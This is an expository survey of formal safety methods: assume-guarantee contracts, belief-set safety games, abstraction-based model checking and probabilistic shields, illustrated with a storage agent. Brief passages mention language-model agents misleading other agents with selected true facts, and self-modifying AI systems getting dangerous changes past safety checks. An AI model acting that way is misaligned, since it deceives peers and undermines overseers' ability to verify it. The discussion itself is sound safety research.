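Even for safety properties, the components must have separate responsibilities. Abadi and Plotkin's *A Logical View of Composition* gives the example of two processes that each control one variable and promise never to decrease it, provided the other process keeps the same promise. Only the process that controls a variable can change it, so induction on the length of a run proves that neither variable decreases. But if both components had the same property M as assumption and guarantee, each would only have to show that M implies M, which is always true, so this reasoning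 would "prove" any M.

Some methods extend circular proofs to liveness. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* gives one such rule and applies it to Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions out of order. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) includes time explicitly in the assumptions, so that every circular chain of claims leads back to an earlier time. The false proof in the copying example then fails, because x can be 1 at step t only if y was 1 at an earlier step, and so on back to the start, where both were 0.

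Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) show that several sound assume-guarantee rules are incomplete, meaning that some true properties cannot be proved with those rules alone.

### Two robots that need each other

Assumptions and guarantees can also help to design strategies that work together. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, give the example of two robots in a pen factory. The first has to keep collecting material from a collection area and delivering it to a machine. The second could block the first by staying in that area forever, so the first has no winning strategy if it treats the second as an opponent, although the two can easily succeed together.

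In the usual kind of contract, each robot must meet its guarantee and its own objective if its assumption holds, and each guarantee must imply the other robot's assumption. Anand and colleagues note that this kind of contract is not sound for liveness properties. In the copying example, both programs meet such a contract, yet neither variable ever becomes 1. Earlier work avoided the problem by allowing only safety properties in contracts, but then a suitable contract may not exist even when the robots could succeed.

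Anand and colleagues instead require each robot to meet its guarantee whatever the other does, and let only its own objective depend on the assumption. The proof is no longer circular, because both guarantees hold unconditionally. Both assumptions therefore hold, so both robots meet their objectives.

In the factory, the second robot guarantees that it will repeatedly leave the collection area, whatever the first robot does. An algorithm finds such guarantees by working on one robot at a time and passing its requirements to the other, until the two sets of requirements are compatible. The algorithm always terminates, and it finds a solution whenever one exists. The robots don't have to share their full objectives with each other or with a central planner.

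### Layers of guarantees for a language-model agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this kind of reasoning for agents based on language models. They argue that one safety check can't be enough, because the information it needs becomes available at different times. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if necessary. Its plan passes through three layers:

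- The **user layer** checks the plan against the instructions and policies before the robot looks at its surroundings. For instance, it rejects a plan that leaves out the water.
- The **operational layer** checks whether the robot is certified to act in the current conditions. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is taking place, and limits the robot's speed in a poorly lit corridor.
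- The **functional layer** controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor.

The user layer's guarantee is the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee is the functional layer's assumption, so the chain is not circular. If a lower layer cannot carry out the plan safely, it reports the problem and the user layer produces a new plan.

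Each guarantee holds only with some probability, and the system counts as safe only if all three hold. If the probabilities are p, q and r, the system is safe with probability at least p + q + r − 2. With 95% for each layer, this lower bound is 85%, however their failures are related. The actual probability is about 85.7% if the failures are independent and 95% if all three layers always fail together.

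Bensalem and colleagues also state a second lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This bound doesn't hold in general because it doesn't subtract the probability that all three layers fail together. If the layers only ever fail all at once, it gives 100% instead of 95%.

The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods for independent samples don't apply. Replacing the language model means estimating the probabilities again. The results apply to a single plan, whereas an always-on agent carries out many.

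Bensalem and colleagues support their argument with a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents did much worse on safe behaviour than on safe content. This fits the claim that checking text is not enough, but it doesn't show that three layers would solve the problem. The architecture also doesn't address usefulness, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a layer could meet its guarantee by blocking every action.

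In an ordinary contract, a component no longer has to meet its guarantee once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. This requires a way to measure how far the agent's behaviour is from what the contract allows. Such measures exist for quantities like time and speed, but not yet for the meaning of a plan written in ordinary language.

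The architecture covers only one agent at a time. If several agents work together, one can mislead another by sharing only selected true facts, even though no message contains a malicious instruction. The user layer checks that a human authorised the plan, but it guarantees nothing about messages from other agents. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every incoming instruction to a verified person.

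## An agent with a partial view: safety when the state is hidden

The strategies so far assume that the agent sees the current state. The storage agent archives 2 units at A3 because it knows that the disk holds 3. Now suppose that it doesn't know how much the disk holds, and that archiving more than that amount also leads to a bad state because it would corrupt the archive.

An agent that sees the level is still safe forever, since it can keep the level at 1 or below without ever archiving too much. A blind agent is not safe. We can follow the set of levels that it has to consider possible:

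1. The disk starts empty and the environment adds 0, 1 or 2 units. The possible levels are {0, 1, 2}.
2. The disk may still be empty, so the agent dare not archive anything, and the set stays the same.
3. The environment adds up to 2 more units, and the set becomes {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. The disk can therefore overflow on the environment's second move.

### One bit of information

Now suppose the agent has a sensor that reports only whether the level is at least 2. The agent archives 2 units if it is, and otherwise nothing. Suppose the level is in {0, 1} at the end of a turn, as it is at the start. After the next delivery it is in {0, 1, 2, 3}, and the sensor narrows this to {0, 1} or {2, 3}. In both cases, the level is in {0, 1} again after the agent acts. This cycle can repeat forever, so the agent is safe even though it may never learn the exact level.

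A sensor that reports whether the level is 3 can warn of a full disk, but after the first delivery it only confirms that the level is in {0, 1, 2}, which the agent already knew. The agent still can't risk archiving anything, and the level can go from 2 to 4 without ever being 3.

A sensor that reports whether the disk holds anything is slightly better. If the disk holds something after the first delivery, the level is 1 or 2, and the agent can archive 1 unit. After the second delivery, the level may be 1, 2 or 3. Archiving 2 units could be too much, and archiving less could leave 2 units on the disk and let it overflow on the environment's third move.

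The difference is in which levels the sensor separates. The safe amounts to archive are the same as in the original storage game: 0 at level 0, 0 or 1 at level 1, 1 or 2 at level 2, and 2 at level 3. Levels 0 and 1 therefore share a safe action, as do levels 2 and 3, but levels 0 and 2 share none, and neither do levels 1 and 3. Of the seven ways to divide the four levels into two groups, only the division into {0, 1} and {2, 3} keeps the agent safe.

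### Belief sets

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, extend this reasoning to any finite game. The agent's *belief set* K contains all the states that are possible given what it has done and observed. When the agent takes an action σ and then observes o, the new belief set is

K′ = Post(K, σ) ∩ γ(o),

where Post(K, σ) contains every state that the environment can bring about after σ from some state in K, and γ(o) contains every state that produces the observation o.

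The agent always knows its belief set, so it can treat belief sets as the states of a new game in which nothing is hidden. A belief set is bad if it contains a bad state, and the attractor algorithm then solves the game as before. *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015) describes the solution as the largest collection of belief sets that contain no bad state and from which some action always keeps the agent inside the collection.

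The agent has a safe strategy in the original game exactly when it has one in the new game. The proof has two directions:

- If a strategy is safe in the new game, the agent can follow it by updating its belief set. The true state is always in that set, and the set never contains a bad state.
- If a strategy based on observations is safe in the original game, the agent can use it in the new one. Every state in a belief set is the end of some play that fits the same observations. If a belief set contained a bad state, one of these plays would already have lost.

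John Reif proved this for safety objectives in 1984. For other objectives, the second direction is harder because a violation may take infinitely long, so Chatterjee and colleagues have to construct an infinite play. They also require that the observations alone determine whether a play meets the objective.

A game with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief sets. If the agent can win with belief set K, it can also win with any nonempty subset of K, because less uncertainty never hurts. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore save space by storing only the largest winning sets. For the agent with the good sensor, two sets, {0, 1} and {2, 3}, represent all six winning belief sets on its turn.

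No method avoids exponential running time in every case. *On the Power of Imperfect Information* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2008) shows that safety games with hidden states are EXPTIME-complete even when the input lists the whole graph. With full information, the same problem takes linear time.

### Why the agent now needs memory

A safe strategy can ignore history when the agent has full information, but it may need history when states are hidden. Suppose the environment adds exactly 1 unit in every odd round and nothing in every even round. A blind agent that knows this can archive 1 unit in odd rounds and nothing in even ones, but without memory it has to do the same thing every round. If it always archives 1 unit, it archives too much in round 2, and if it never archives, the disk overflows in round 7.

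The memory an agent needs can also be exponential. In a construction by Berwanger and Doyen, the environment secretly places a token on one of three loops, with 2, 3 and 5 places. The token moves one place per step. At each step the agent names a loop, and it loses if it names the token's loop just as the token completes a lap. At step 6, for example, the agent has to name the loop with 5 places, because a token on either of the others would be completing a lap. At step 30 no choice is safe, so something must send the token back to its starting place before then. To play safely up to that point, the agent has to count 29 steps in a game with 10 places. With n loops, the first step with no safe choice is the product of the first n primes, which grows exponentially, while the number of places grows only a little faster than n².

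### When neither side can be sure

A blind storage agent has no safe strategy, but the environment has no strategy that is sure to beat it either. Whatever rule the environment uses to choose its deliveries, some sequence of archiving keeps the disk safe, and the agent might happen to choose it. In the earlier full-information games, by contrast, one of the two always has a winning strategy.

But an agent can't rely on luck to keep running forever. If the environment picks 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability, a blind agent loses within any two rounds with probability at least 1/9, whatever it does. Chatterjee and colleagues note that choosing actions at random doesn't help with safety objectives. An agent can stay safe with probability 1 only if it has a strategy that is certain to be safe.

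Randomness can help an agent that has to reach a goal. The tutorial *Games with Imperfect Information*, by Doyen and Raskin, gives an example with three coins that the player can't see. At the start, two show heads and one shows tails. On each turn the player chooses a coin to turn over, and the opponent may then swap the other two. The player wins if all three show heads and loses if all three show tails.

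No deterministic strategy is sure to win, because an opponent who can predict the player's choices can always move the tail away from the next one. A player who chooses at random, and turns a coin back after a wrong guess, wins with probability 1. But a player who only wants to avoid losing needs no randomness and can name the same coin every time, because the other two coins never both show tails.

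### Learning what to remember

Belief sets become unmanageable when there are infinitely many states, as with a robot whose position can be any real number. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) presents a tool called Verena that looks for a compact summary of the belief set instead.

The paper's main example is a robot that flies towards a wall with two doors, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. Each step, the robot moves forward 1 unit and can change its altitude by up to 1 unit. It starts at an unknown altitude between 0 and 6. One step into the flight, a beacon reports the altitude once, with an error of exactly 1 unit, but the robot doesn't know whether the report is too high or too low. The wall is six steps further on.

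The robot can still get through safely, though it never finds out which door it used. It remembers the reported altitude w, adds each of its own later movements to w, and steers until w is between 1 and 2. If the report was too high, the true altitude is w − 1, which is in the lower door. If the report was too low, the true altitude is w + 1, which is in the upper door.

A robot without memory can't do this. It can respond to the report only on the step when it receives it. A single movement reaches the target only for reports within a range 3 units wide, but the reports that leave the robot unsure of its altitude span 4 units.

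The summary must keep the right details. If the robot recorded only that its altitude was between w − 1 and w + 1, that range would include the stretch of wall between the doors, and the robot could not prove it was safe.

Verena first explores all safe plays up to a small horizon h and calculates the belief sets that arise. Many of these have the same form and differ only in their numbers, so Verena replaces the numbers with memory variables such as w. It then solves a full-information game whose states are the values of these variables. If it finds no safe strategy, it increases h and tries again.

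A successful search also produces a proof, which consists of a relation between memory values and the states they may stand for, and a set Φ of memory values. The proof has to show that:

- the initial memory value is in Φ and covers every possible starting state;
- every memory value in Φ stands only for safe states;
- after the agent's action and any response from the environment, the new memory value is in Φ and covers the new state.

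These conditions are an invariant in Lamport's sense, applied to what the agent remembers. They therefore guarantee safety for a run of any length, even though Verena explored only short runs.

Verena's answer is correct whether it returns a safe strategy or reports that none exists. But it may run forever, since no algorithm can solve every safety game with infinitely many states, even when nothing is hidden. Pan and colleagues tested it on 30 problems from drone control, robot navigation, spacecraft landing and network traffic. A safe strategy existed for 20 of them and not for the other 10. Verena solved 29 within the 300-second limit, in a median time of 15.6 seconds.

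They also ran weaker versions of the tool on these 30 problems and 15 others with finitely many actions:

| Version | Problems solved out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Full tool | 44 |
| Remembers only the last observation | 22 |
| Remembers the last two observations | 27 |
| Remembers the last three observations | 27 |
| Ignores what memory values reveal about the hidden state | 6 |

A longer record of recent observations was therefore a poor substitute for the right summary. In the beacon example, the one useful report soon drops out of any record of fixed length.

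Small changes in what the agent can observe can also change what it must remember. In one network problem, a sender must find an unknown bandwidth by raising its rate without overshooting by more than 1 unit. If it learns immediately whether data were lost, it only needs to remember a lower and an upper bound on the bandwidth. If it learns one round late, it must also remember the rate whose result it doesn't know yet.

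These guarantees are certain because the model puts firm limits on the sensor's errors. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) deals with sensors whose errors are random and estimated from data. Its lower bound on the probability of staying safe for H steps has the form pᴴ, so if p is less than 1, the bound falls towards 0 as the agent keeps running.

### When the analyst has the partial view

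An agent may see everything it needs while the person checking it works with a simplified model. *Model checking* is a way of testing automatically whether a model of a system has a given property. Real systems often have too many states to check one by one, so analysts put similar states into groups. Grumberg, Lange and colleagues (2007), in *When not losing is better than winning*, use two kinds of moves between such groups:

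- A *may-move* leads from one group to another if at least one state in the first has a move into the second.
- A *must-move* requires every state in the first group to have a move into the second.

A verifier, who tries to show that the property holds, then plays against a refuter, who tries to show that it fails. Either player can use a may-move that is not a must-move, but a player who does so can at best tie. A play is also a tie if it ends at a basic fact that is true of some states in a group and false of others. Endless play counts in the verifier's favour for a property such as "the disk never overflows". It does not by itself cause a tie.

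A player has a non-losing strategy exactly when the other player has no winning strategy, so at least one of them always has a non-losing strategy. If only the verifier has a non-losing strategy, the property is true of the real system, and if only the refuter does, it is false. If both do, the verdict is "unknown".

As with Conway's free games, the result can be found by solving two games without ties. The first removes the verifier's uncertain moves and counts uncertain facts against the verifier. The second does the same to the refuter. The verdict is "true" if the verifier wins the first game, "false" if the refuter wins the second, and "unknown" otherwise.

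### Two agents with the same verdict

Two storage agents see the level and always archive as much as they can. The normal one can archive 2 units per turn and the slow one only 1. An earlier section showed that the normal agent is safe forever if it starts with an empty disk, while the slow one can overflow on the environment's third move.

Suppose an analyst puts levels 0 to 3 at the end of a turn into one group and all overflows into another. For both agents, there is a may-move from the first group to the second because a disk at level 2 can overflow in the next round, but no must-move because an empty disk can't. The refuter can avoid losing by using the may-move, and the verifier can't lose because the refuter has no must-move to an overflow. So the verdict for both agents is "unknown".

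The two agents have the same coarse model, so no analysis of that model could tell them apart. An analyst who took "not shown to lose" to mean "safe" would approve the slow agent along with the normal one. In a loopy game, a player with a non-losing strategy can survive, but the verifier's non-losing strategy means only that the coarse model contains no proof of failure.

De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan reach the same conclusion for two-player games in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*. When neither player has a strategy guaranteed to work in the coarse model, one way of filling in the details may let the first player win, and another may let the second player win.

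### Using a tie to find the missing detail

The non-losing strategies are still useful for finding where the model is too coarse. Grumberg and colleagues play the two strategies against each other, which always produces a tie. They then follow this play until they find an uncertain fact, or an uncertain move by the player who would otherwise have won, and split the group where it occurs.

For the storage agents, the first uncertain move is from the group {0, 1, 2, 3} to an overflow. Only levels 2 and 3 have such a move, so the analyst splits the group into {0, 1} and {2, 3}. The normal agent never leaves {0, 1}, so its analysis is finished. In a single round, the slow agent can get to level 2 from level 1 but not from level 0, so the move from {0, 1} to {2, 3} is uncertain, and the analyst has to split {0, 1} as well.

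| Groups of safe levels | Normal agent never overflows | Slow agent never overflows |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | unknown | unknown |
| {0, 1}, {2, 3} | true | unknown |
| {0}, {1}, {2, 3} | true | false |

In the last row, must-moves lead from {0} to {1}, then to {2, 3}, and then to an overflow, so the environment wins in three moves.

If the real system has finitely many states, this process always ends with a definite answer. It also doesn't change the parts of the model where one player already has a winning strategy, so the model doesn't grow unnecessarily.

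*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) covers the case where agents can't see the whole state and the analyst can't check every state. It uses a logic that describes what groups of agents can achieve. When information is hidden, checking formulas of this logic is undecidable if the agents can remember everything they have observed. Even for agents without memory, checking is so hard that a simplified model must be very coarse to help much, and a model that coarse can leave out the details needed to decide whether a formula holds.

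## Chance failures: what becomes of never when every step carries risk

An agent that sees the whole state can still lose if its actions sometimes fail. Suppose the storage agent knows the level and the environment always adds 2 units, but each attempt to archive fails independently with probability 0.01, leaving the data on the disk.

No strategy beats trying to archive 2 units in every round. As long as the attempts succeed, the level rises to 2 and returns to 0 in each round. A single failure leaves 2 units in place, so the next delivery raises the level to 4 and causes an overflow.

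The agent gets through N rounds without a failure with probability 0.99ᴺ. This is 0.505 after 68 rounds and just under 0.5 after 69. In general, if every step carries the same independent risk p, the chance of at least one failure in N steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each step carries a small, independent probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure passes one half after about 0.69/p steps. An agent that acts once a second takes 86,400 actions a day. With a risk of one in a million per action, its chance of failing is about 8% per day and passes one half after about eight days.

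A larger disk only delays the loss. With a capacity of 5, the agent survives one failure but not a second, because it can never archive more than the 2 units that arrive each round. A faster agent could recover from single failures, but enough failures in a row would still fill its disk. Over unlimited time, such a run occurs with probability 1, however large the disk is.

### When the risks have a finite sum

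The outlook is better if the risk falls over time. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be independent risks, each below 1. The chance of surviving forever is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and it is positive exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. The proof has two parts:

- **Infinite sum:** Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the chance of surviving N steps is at most e to the power −(p₁ + … + p_N). This tends to 0 as the sum grows without limit.
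- **Finite sum:** From some step onwards, the remaining risks add up to at most 1/2. The chance of any failure after that step is at most this sum, so the agent survives the rest with probability at least 1/2. It also has a positive chance of getting through the finitely many earlier steps.

A risk per round that falls towards 0 does not guarantee a positive chance of surviving forever. If the risk in round t is 1/(t + 1)², the chance of surviving N rounds is (N + 2)/(2N + 2), which tends to one half as N grows. If the risk is 1/(t + 1), that chance is 1/(N + 1), which tends to 0.

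| Rounds survived | Risk always 0.01 | Risk 1/(t + 1) | Risk 1/(t + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| all | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The storage agent could lower its risk by making several attempts to archive in each round, if it had the time. All of k independent attempts fail with probability 1/100ᵏ. Two attempts per round reduce the risk to a constant 1 in 10,000, so the chance of failure still passes one half after about 6,900 rounds. Suppose instead that the agent allows for as many attempts as the round number has digits. The risks then add up to

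9 × 0.01 + 90 × 0.0001 + 900 × 0.000001 + … = 0.1.

The agent now survives forever with probability at least 90%, and it needs at most six attempts in each of the first 999,999 rounds. This works only if the attempts are independent. A broken cable that makes one attempt fail will make the others fail too.

When risks are dependent, the chance of ever failing still cannot exceed their sum, but an infinite sum no longer makes failure certain. If 1% of agents have a hidden defect that makes every action fail, each action by a randomly chosen agent carries a 1% risk, yet 99% of agents never fail.

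*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) applies the same condition to AI systems that modify themselves, where the risk at each step is that a safety check accepts a dangerous change. If the risks have a finite sum, the system is guaranteed only a positive probability of staying safe, such as the 50% in the table. Scrivens calls such a system almost surely safe, which is too strong because *almost surely* means with probability 1.

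### Reaching a state where safety is certain

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a game against chance. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities are known. Let K be the set of states from which the agent can avoid bad states with certainty. The attractor algorithm finds K if we treat chance as an opponent.

If an MDP has finitely many states and actions, the best chance of staying safe forever equals the best chance of reaching K without first entering a bad state. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, prove a version of this. A direct proof goes as follows:

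1. An agent that reaches K can stay safe from then on. So the best chance of staying safe is at least the best chance of reaching K.
2. Suppose the agent is in a state that is neither bad nor in K. An opponent who controlled chance could then force play into a bad state within n steps, where n is the number of states.
3. Let q be the smallest positive probability in the process. Chance makes the same moves as this opponent with probability at least qⁿ, whatever the agent does.
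4. The agent can therefore last m periods of n steps each without entering K or a bad state with probability at most (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ. This tends to 0 as m grows, so the runs that stay safe forever without reaching K have a total probability of 0.

For the unreliable storage agent, K is empty on any finite disk, so its chance of staying safe forever is 0. Suppose instead that after each successful round, an operator has a 2% chance of installing an archiver that never fails. In each round, the agent fails with probability 0.01 and gets the new archiver with probability 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. Its chance of staying safe forever is therefore 0.0198/0.0298, or about 66%.

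The valve from an earlier section helps even more if, before setting the valve, the agent can tell whether archiving has failed. It can then close the intake whenever more than 1 unit remains and reopen it after archiving has worked, so the disk never overflows. The intake also opens infinitely often almost surely, since only an endless run of failures could keep it closed forever.

To calculate the best chance of staying safe forever, Omidi and colleagues give the agent one point for every step in a safe state and make bad states impossible to leave. A run that stays safe forever then averages one point per step in the long run, and a run that ever fails averages zero. The highest expected average is therefore the best chance, and a standard linear program can find it.

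Könighofer and colleagues remark that allowing a small risk over an infinite horizon is almost as strict as demanding absolute safety. In a finite MDP, the agent may then take risks on the way to K, but K must still exist and be reachable.

With infinitely many states, the agent may survive without ever being certain of safety. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) mentions a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4. If the gambler has k units and bets 1 unit at a time, the chance of ruin is (2/3)ᵏ. This chance is never zero, but it falls as the capital grows, and the capital can grow without limit.

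Kiefer and colleagues also describe a process in which the agent chooses from an infinite list of options in each round. Later options are safer, but none is free of risk. An agent that counts the rounds and moves down the list can make its total risk as small as it likes. An agent with finite memory loses with probability 1, because its risk per round cannot keep falling. The storage agent with a growing number of attempts falls outside the theorem about finite MDPs in the same way.

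Having infinitely many states is not enough to give a system a positive probability of staying safe forever. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems whose state can vary continuously within a bounded region, and assumes that the next state depends continuously on the present state and a random disturbance. Such a system can stay in the region forever with positive probability only if part of the region is *robustly invariant*, meaning that no possible disturbance can push the system out of that part.

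### Small risks that pass one by one

When every action carries some risk, a classical shield has no safe action to allow. Designers may therefore want a shield that keeps the total probability of ever reaching a bad state below a limit, such as 10%. Limiting the risk of each action may not be enough to achieve this.

Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step the agent can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The limit on the total risk is also 0.1, so the agent may choose B once. Their shield allows any action after which the agent could still keep its remaining risk within the limit. It therefore allows B at every step, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that chooses B all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

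Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, find the same problem in *δ-shields*. A δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available in the same state, assuming that the agent plays as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if the probability of reaching a bad state is higher by more than a set factor.

In one example, the agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable risk of 0.1. Each choice is between a safe action and one with a risk of 0.1. The total risk is 0.1 if the agent takes no optional risk, 0.19 if it takes one, and 0.271 if it takes both. If the limit is 0.2, the agent may take either optional risk but not both. A δ-shield, however, cannot distinguish the two choices, because the risky action raises the remaining risk from 0.1 to 0.19 each time. It must therefore allow both risky actions or block both.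 To allow either one but not both, a shield must record what the agent did at the first choice.

### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Memory solves that problem, but it does not solve the one in an example from Heck and colleagues, where chance sends the agent left or right with probability 1/2 each. On either side, the agent can choose a safe action or a fatal one, which always leads to a bad state. The total risk may not exceed 1/2.

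| Policy on the left | Policy on the right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| fatal | safe | 1/2 | yes |
| safe | fatal | 1/2 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield is both safe, meaning that every agent behind it stays within the limit, and maximally permissive, meaning that it never changes what an agent does if the agent's policy is already within the limit. If the policy in the last row is put behind this shield, the shield has to interfere on at least one side.

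- If it interferes on the left, it also interferes with the policy in the second row. The two policies do exactly the same thing on the left, and the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. But the second policy was within the limit.
- If it does not interfere on the left, it must interfere on the right. It then also interferes with the policy in the third row, which was within the limit too.

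Either way, the shield is not maximally permissive, so no shield has both properties. The proof also covers shields that replace an action only some of the time, since even occasional replacement changes the policy.

Heck and colleagues extend the result to every limit strictly between 0 and 1 by adding a chance event before the example. For a limit of 0.1, this event could lead to a bad state with probability 0.05, to the choice between left and right with probability 0.1, and otherwise to permanent safety. If r is the risk in the original example, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.1r, which is at most 0.1 exactly when r is at most 1/2.

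The conflict doesn't arise when the limit is 0, because every branch must then be free of risk, whatever happens on the others. When the limit is positive, the risk allowed on one branch depends on the risk taken on the others, but the shield observes only the branch that occurs. Someone who knew the agent's whole policy in advance could avoid this problem by calculating its total risk.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

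A shield cannot determine what the agent would have done elsewhere, so it has to rely on an assumption. Heck and colleagues describe three kinds of shield that handle this assumption differently.

An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have played as safely as possible on all other branches. For each choice the agent has made so far, it takes the extra risk compared with the safest choice and weights it by the probability of reaching that point. It interferes only when the sum of these weighted risks would exceed the allowance. It never blocks a policy that is within the limit, but it may let through policies that exceed it.

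A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It allows a risky action only after the agent's safer choices have brought the total risk within the limit even in this worst case. It always keeps the total risk within the limit but blocks many harmless policies.

In the example with two optional risks and a limit of 0.2, suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first one. This adds 0.045 to its risk, which is within the allowance of 0.1, so the optimistic shield permits the toss. The pessimistic shield starts from a worst case of 0.271, which must fall by 0.071 to meet the limit. The toss lowers it by only 0.0405, so this shield blocks the toss. If the agent chooses the safe action outright, the worst case falls by 0.081, and the agent may then take the second risk.

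A *saturated* shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. There are usually many such shields. With the choice between left and right, one allows the fatal action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Others let the agent choose it on both sides with limited probability, for instance up to 1/2 on each.

| Shield | Where it allows the fatal action | Highest total risk |
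|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | on both sides | 1 |
| Pessimistic | on neither side | 0 |
| Saturated | on one side, or partly on both | 1/2 |

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one, so they approximate it. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of choices that the agent has made or tried to make. They allow each choice in turn if even the riskiest policy the shield would then permit stays within the risk limit. The order matters because allowing a less useful choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a better one later.

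The shield can also start without a log and learn from each run of the agent, but it must change its rules only between runs. If it could change them during a run, it would allow the fatal action on the left whenever chance sent the agent left, and on the right whenever chance sent it right, so the total risk would be 1.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery grids, and a task in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. They used three agents and three risk limits for each task. The table shows the results for a greedy agent, which ignores safety, with a risk limit of 20%. In the last three columns, the first number is the total risk and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The per-action shield here is a δ-shield that limits the increase in risk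 itself instead of the factor.

| Task | Risk without shield | Classical shield | Per-action shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Small drone grid | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, about 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone grid | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

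The per-action shield broke the limit in two of the four tasks, where it hardly interfered. On the large drone grid it gave the agent more freedom at less risk than the shield built from a log, but nothing guaranteed this. The shields that learned from run to run were only slightly more restrictive than those built from a log. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the per-action shield.

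Shields without memory were often much more restrictive than those with memory. On the small drone grid, the memoryless shield allowed 24% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 66% for the version with memory. In the battery task, though, the memoryless shield allowed slightly more. In most cases the shields came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 logged choices, and even the slowest could check about 700 choices per second.

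In all these tasks the agent could have avoided every risk, as the zeros for the classical shield show. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about agents that face some risk whatever they do.

### What a designer can specify instead

Heck and colleagues' limit applies to the whole run, however long, and they assume that at least one policy can meet it. No policy can meet it for the unreliable storage agent, because its finite disk eventually overflows with probability 1. The designer then has to change either the requirement or the system.

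Könighofer and colleagues suggest limiting the risk over a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. If the limit is 5%, the storage agent can run for five rounds, and an agent with a one-in-a-million risk per second can run for about 14 hours.

A risk allowance for a fixed period makes sense if the agent stops at the end of the period or the danger ends then. If an operator keeps restarting the agent with a new allowance of 5%, the total risk passes one half after 14 periods. A shield that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead has the same weakness. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software tool for such shields. In one example, the shield limits the risk over the next 15 steps to 5%. An agent could stay within this limit at every step while taking a 5% risk each time, provided it always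 had a safe way to continue. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the least risky one.

Such shields can still be useful in practice. Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone in a simulated city where the wind blew it off course with a probability of 5%. Their shields looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0, 3% or 5%. Stricter shields led to fewer crashes. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly all the way round a building, while the other two let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than it flew without a shield. With the 3% and 5% shields, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or none.

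Another option is to limit the total risk over the agent's lifetime and let the agent choose when to take it. The agent may then need to keep track of time. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) includes a proof that, for the same required level of safety, a policy that depends on time can have a probability of reaching its goal that is almost 1 higher than that of any policy that ignores time.

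In a small example, each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of finishing it, and 1% of finishes are catastrophic. The agent can safely stop between attempts, and the total risk of catastrophe must not exceed 0.9%. An agent that ignores time and is ever willing to try will keep trying until it finishes the task, at a total risk of 1%. That exceeds the limit, so this agent must never try. An agent that counts its attempts can make up to 21 and then stop, which gives it about an 88% chance of success at a total risk of 0.89%.

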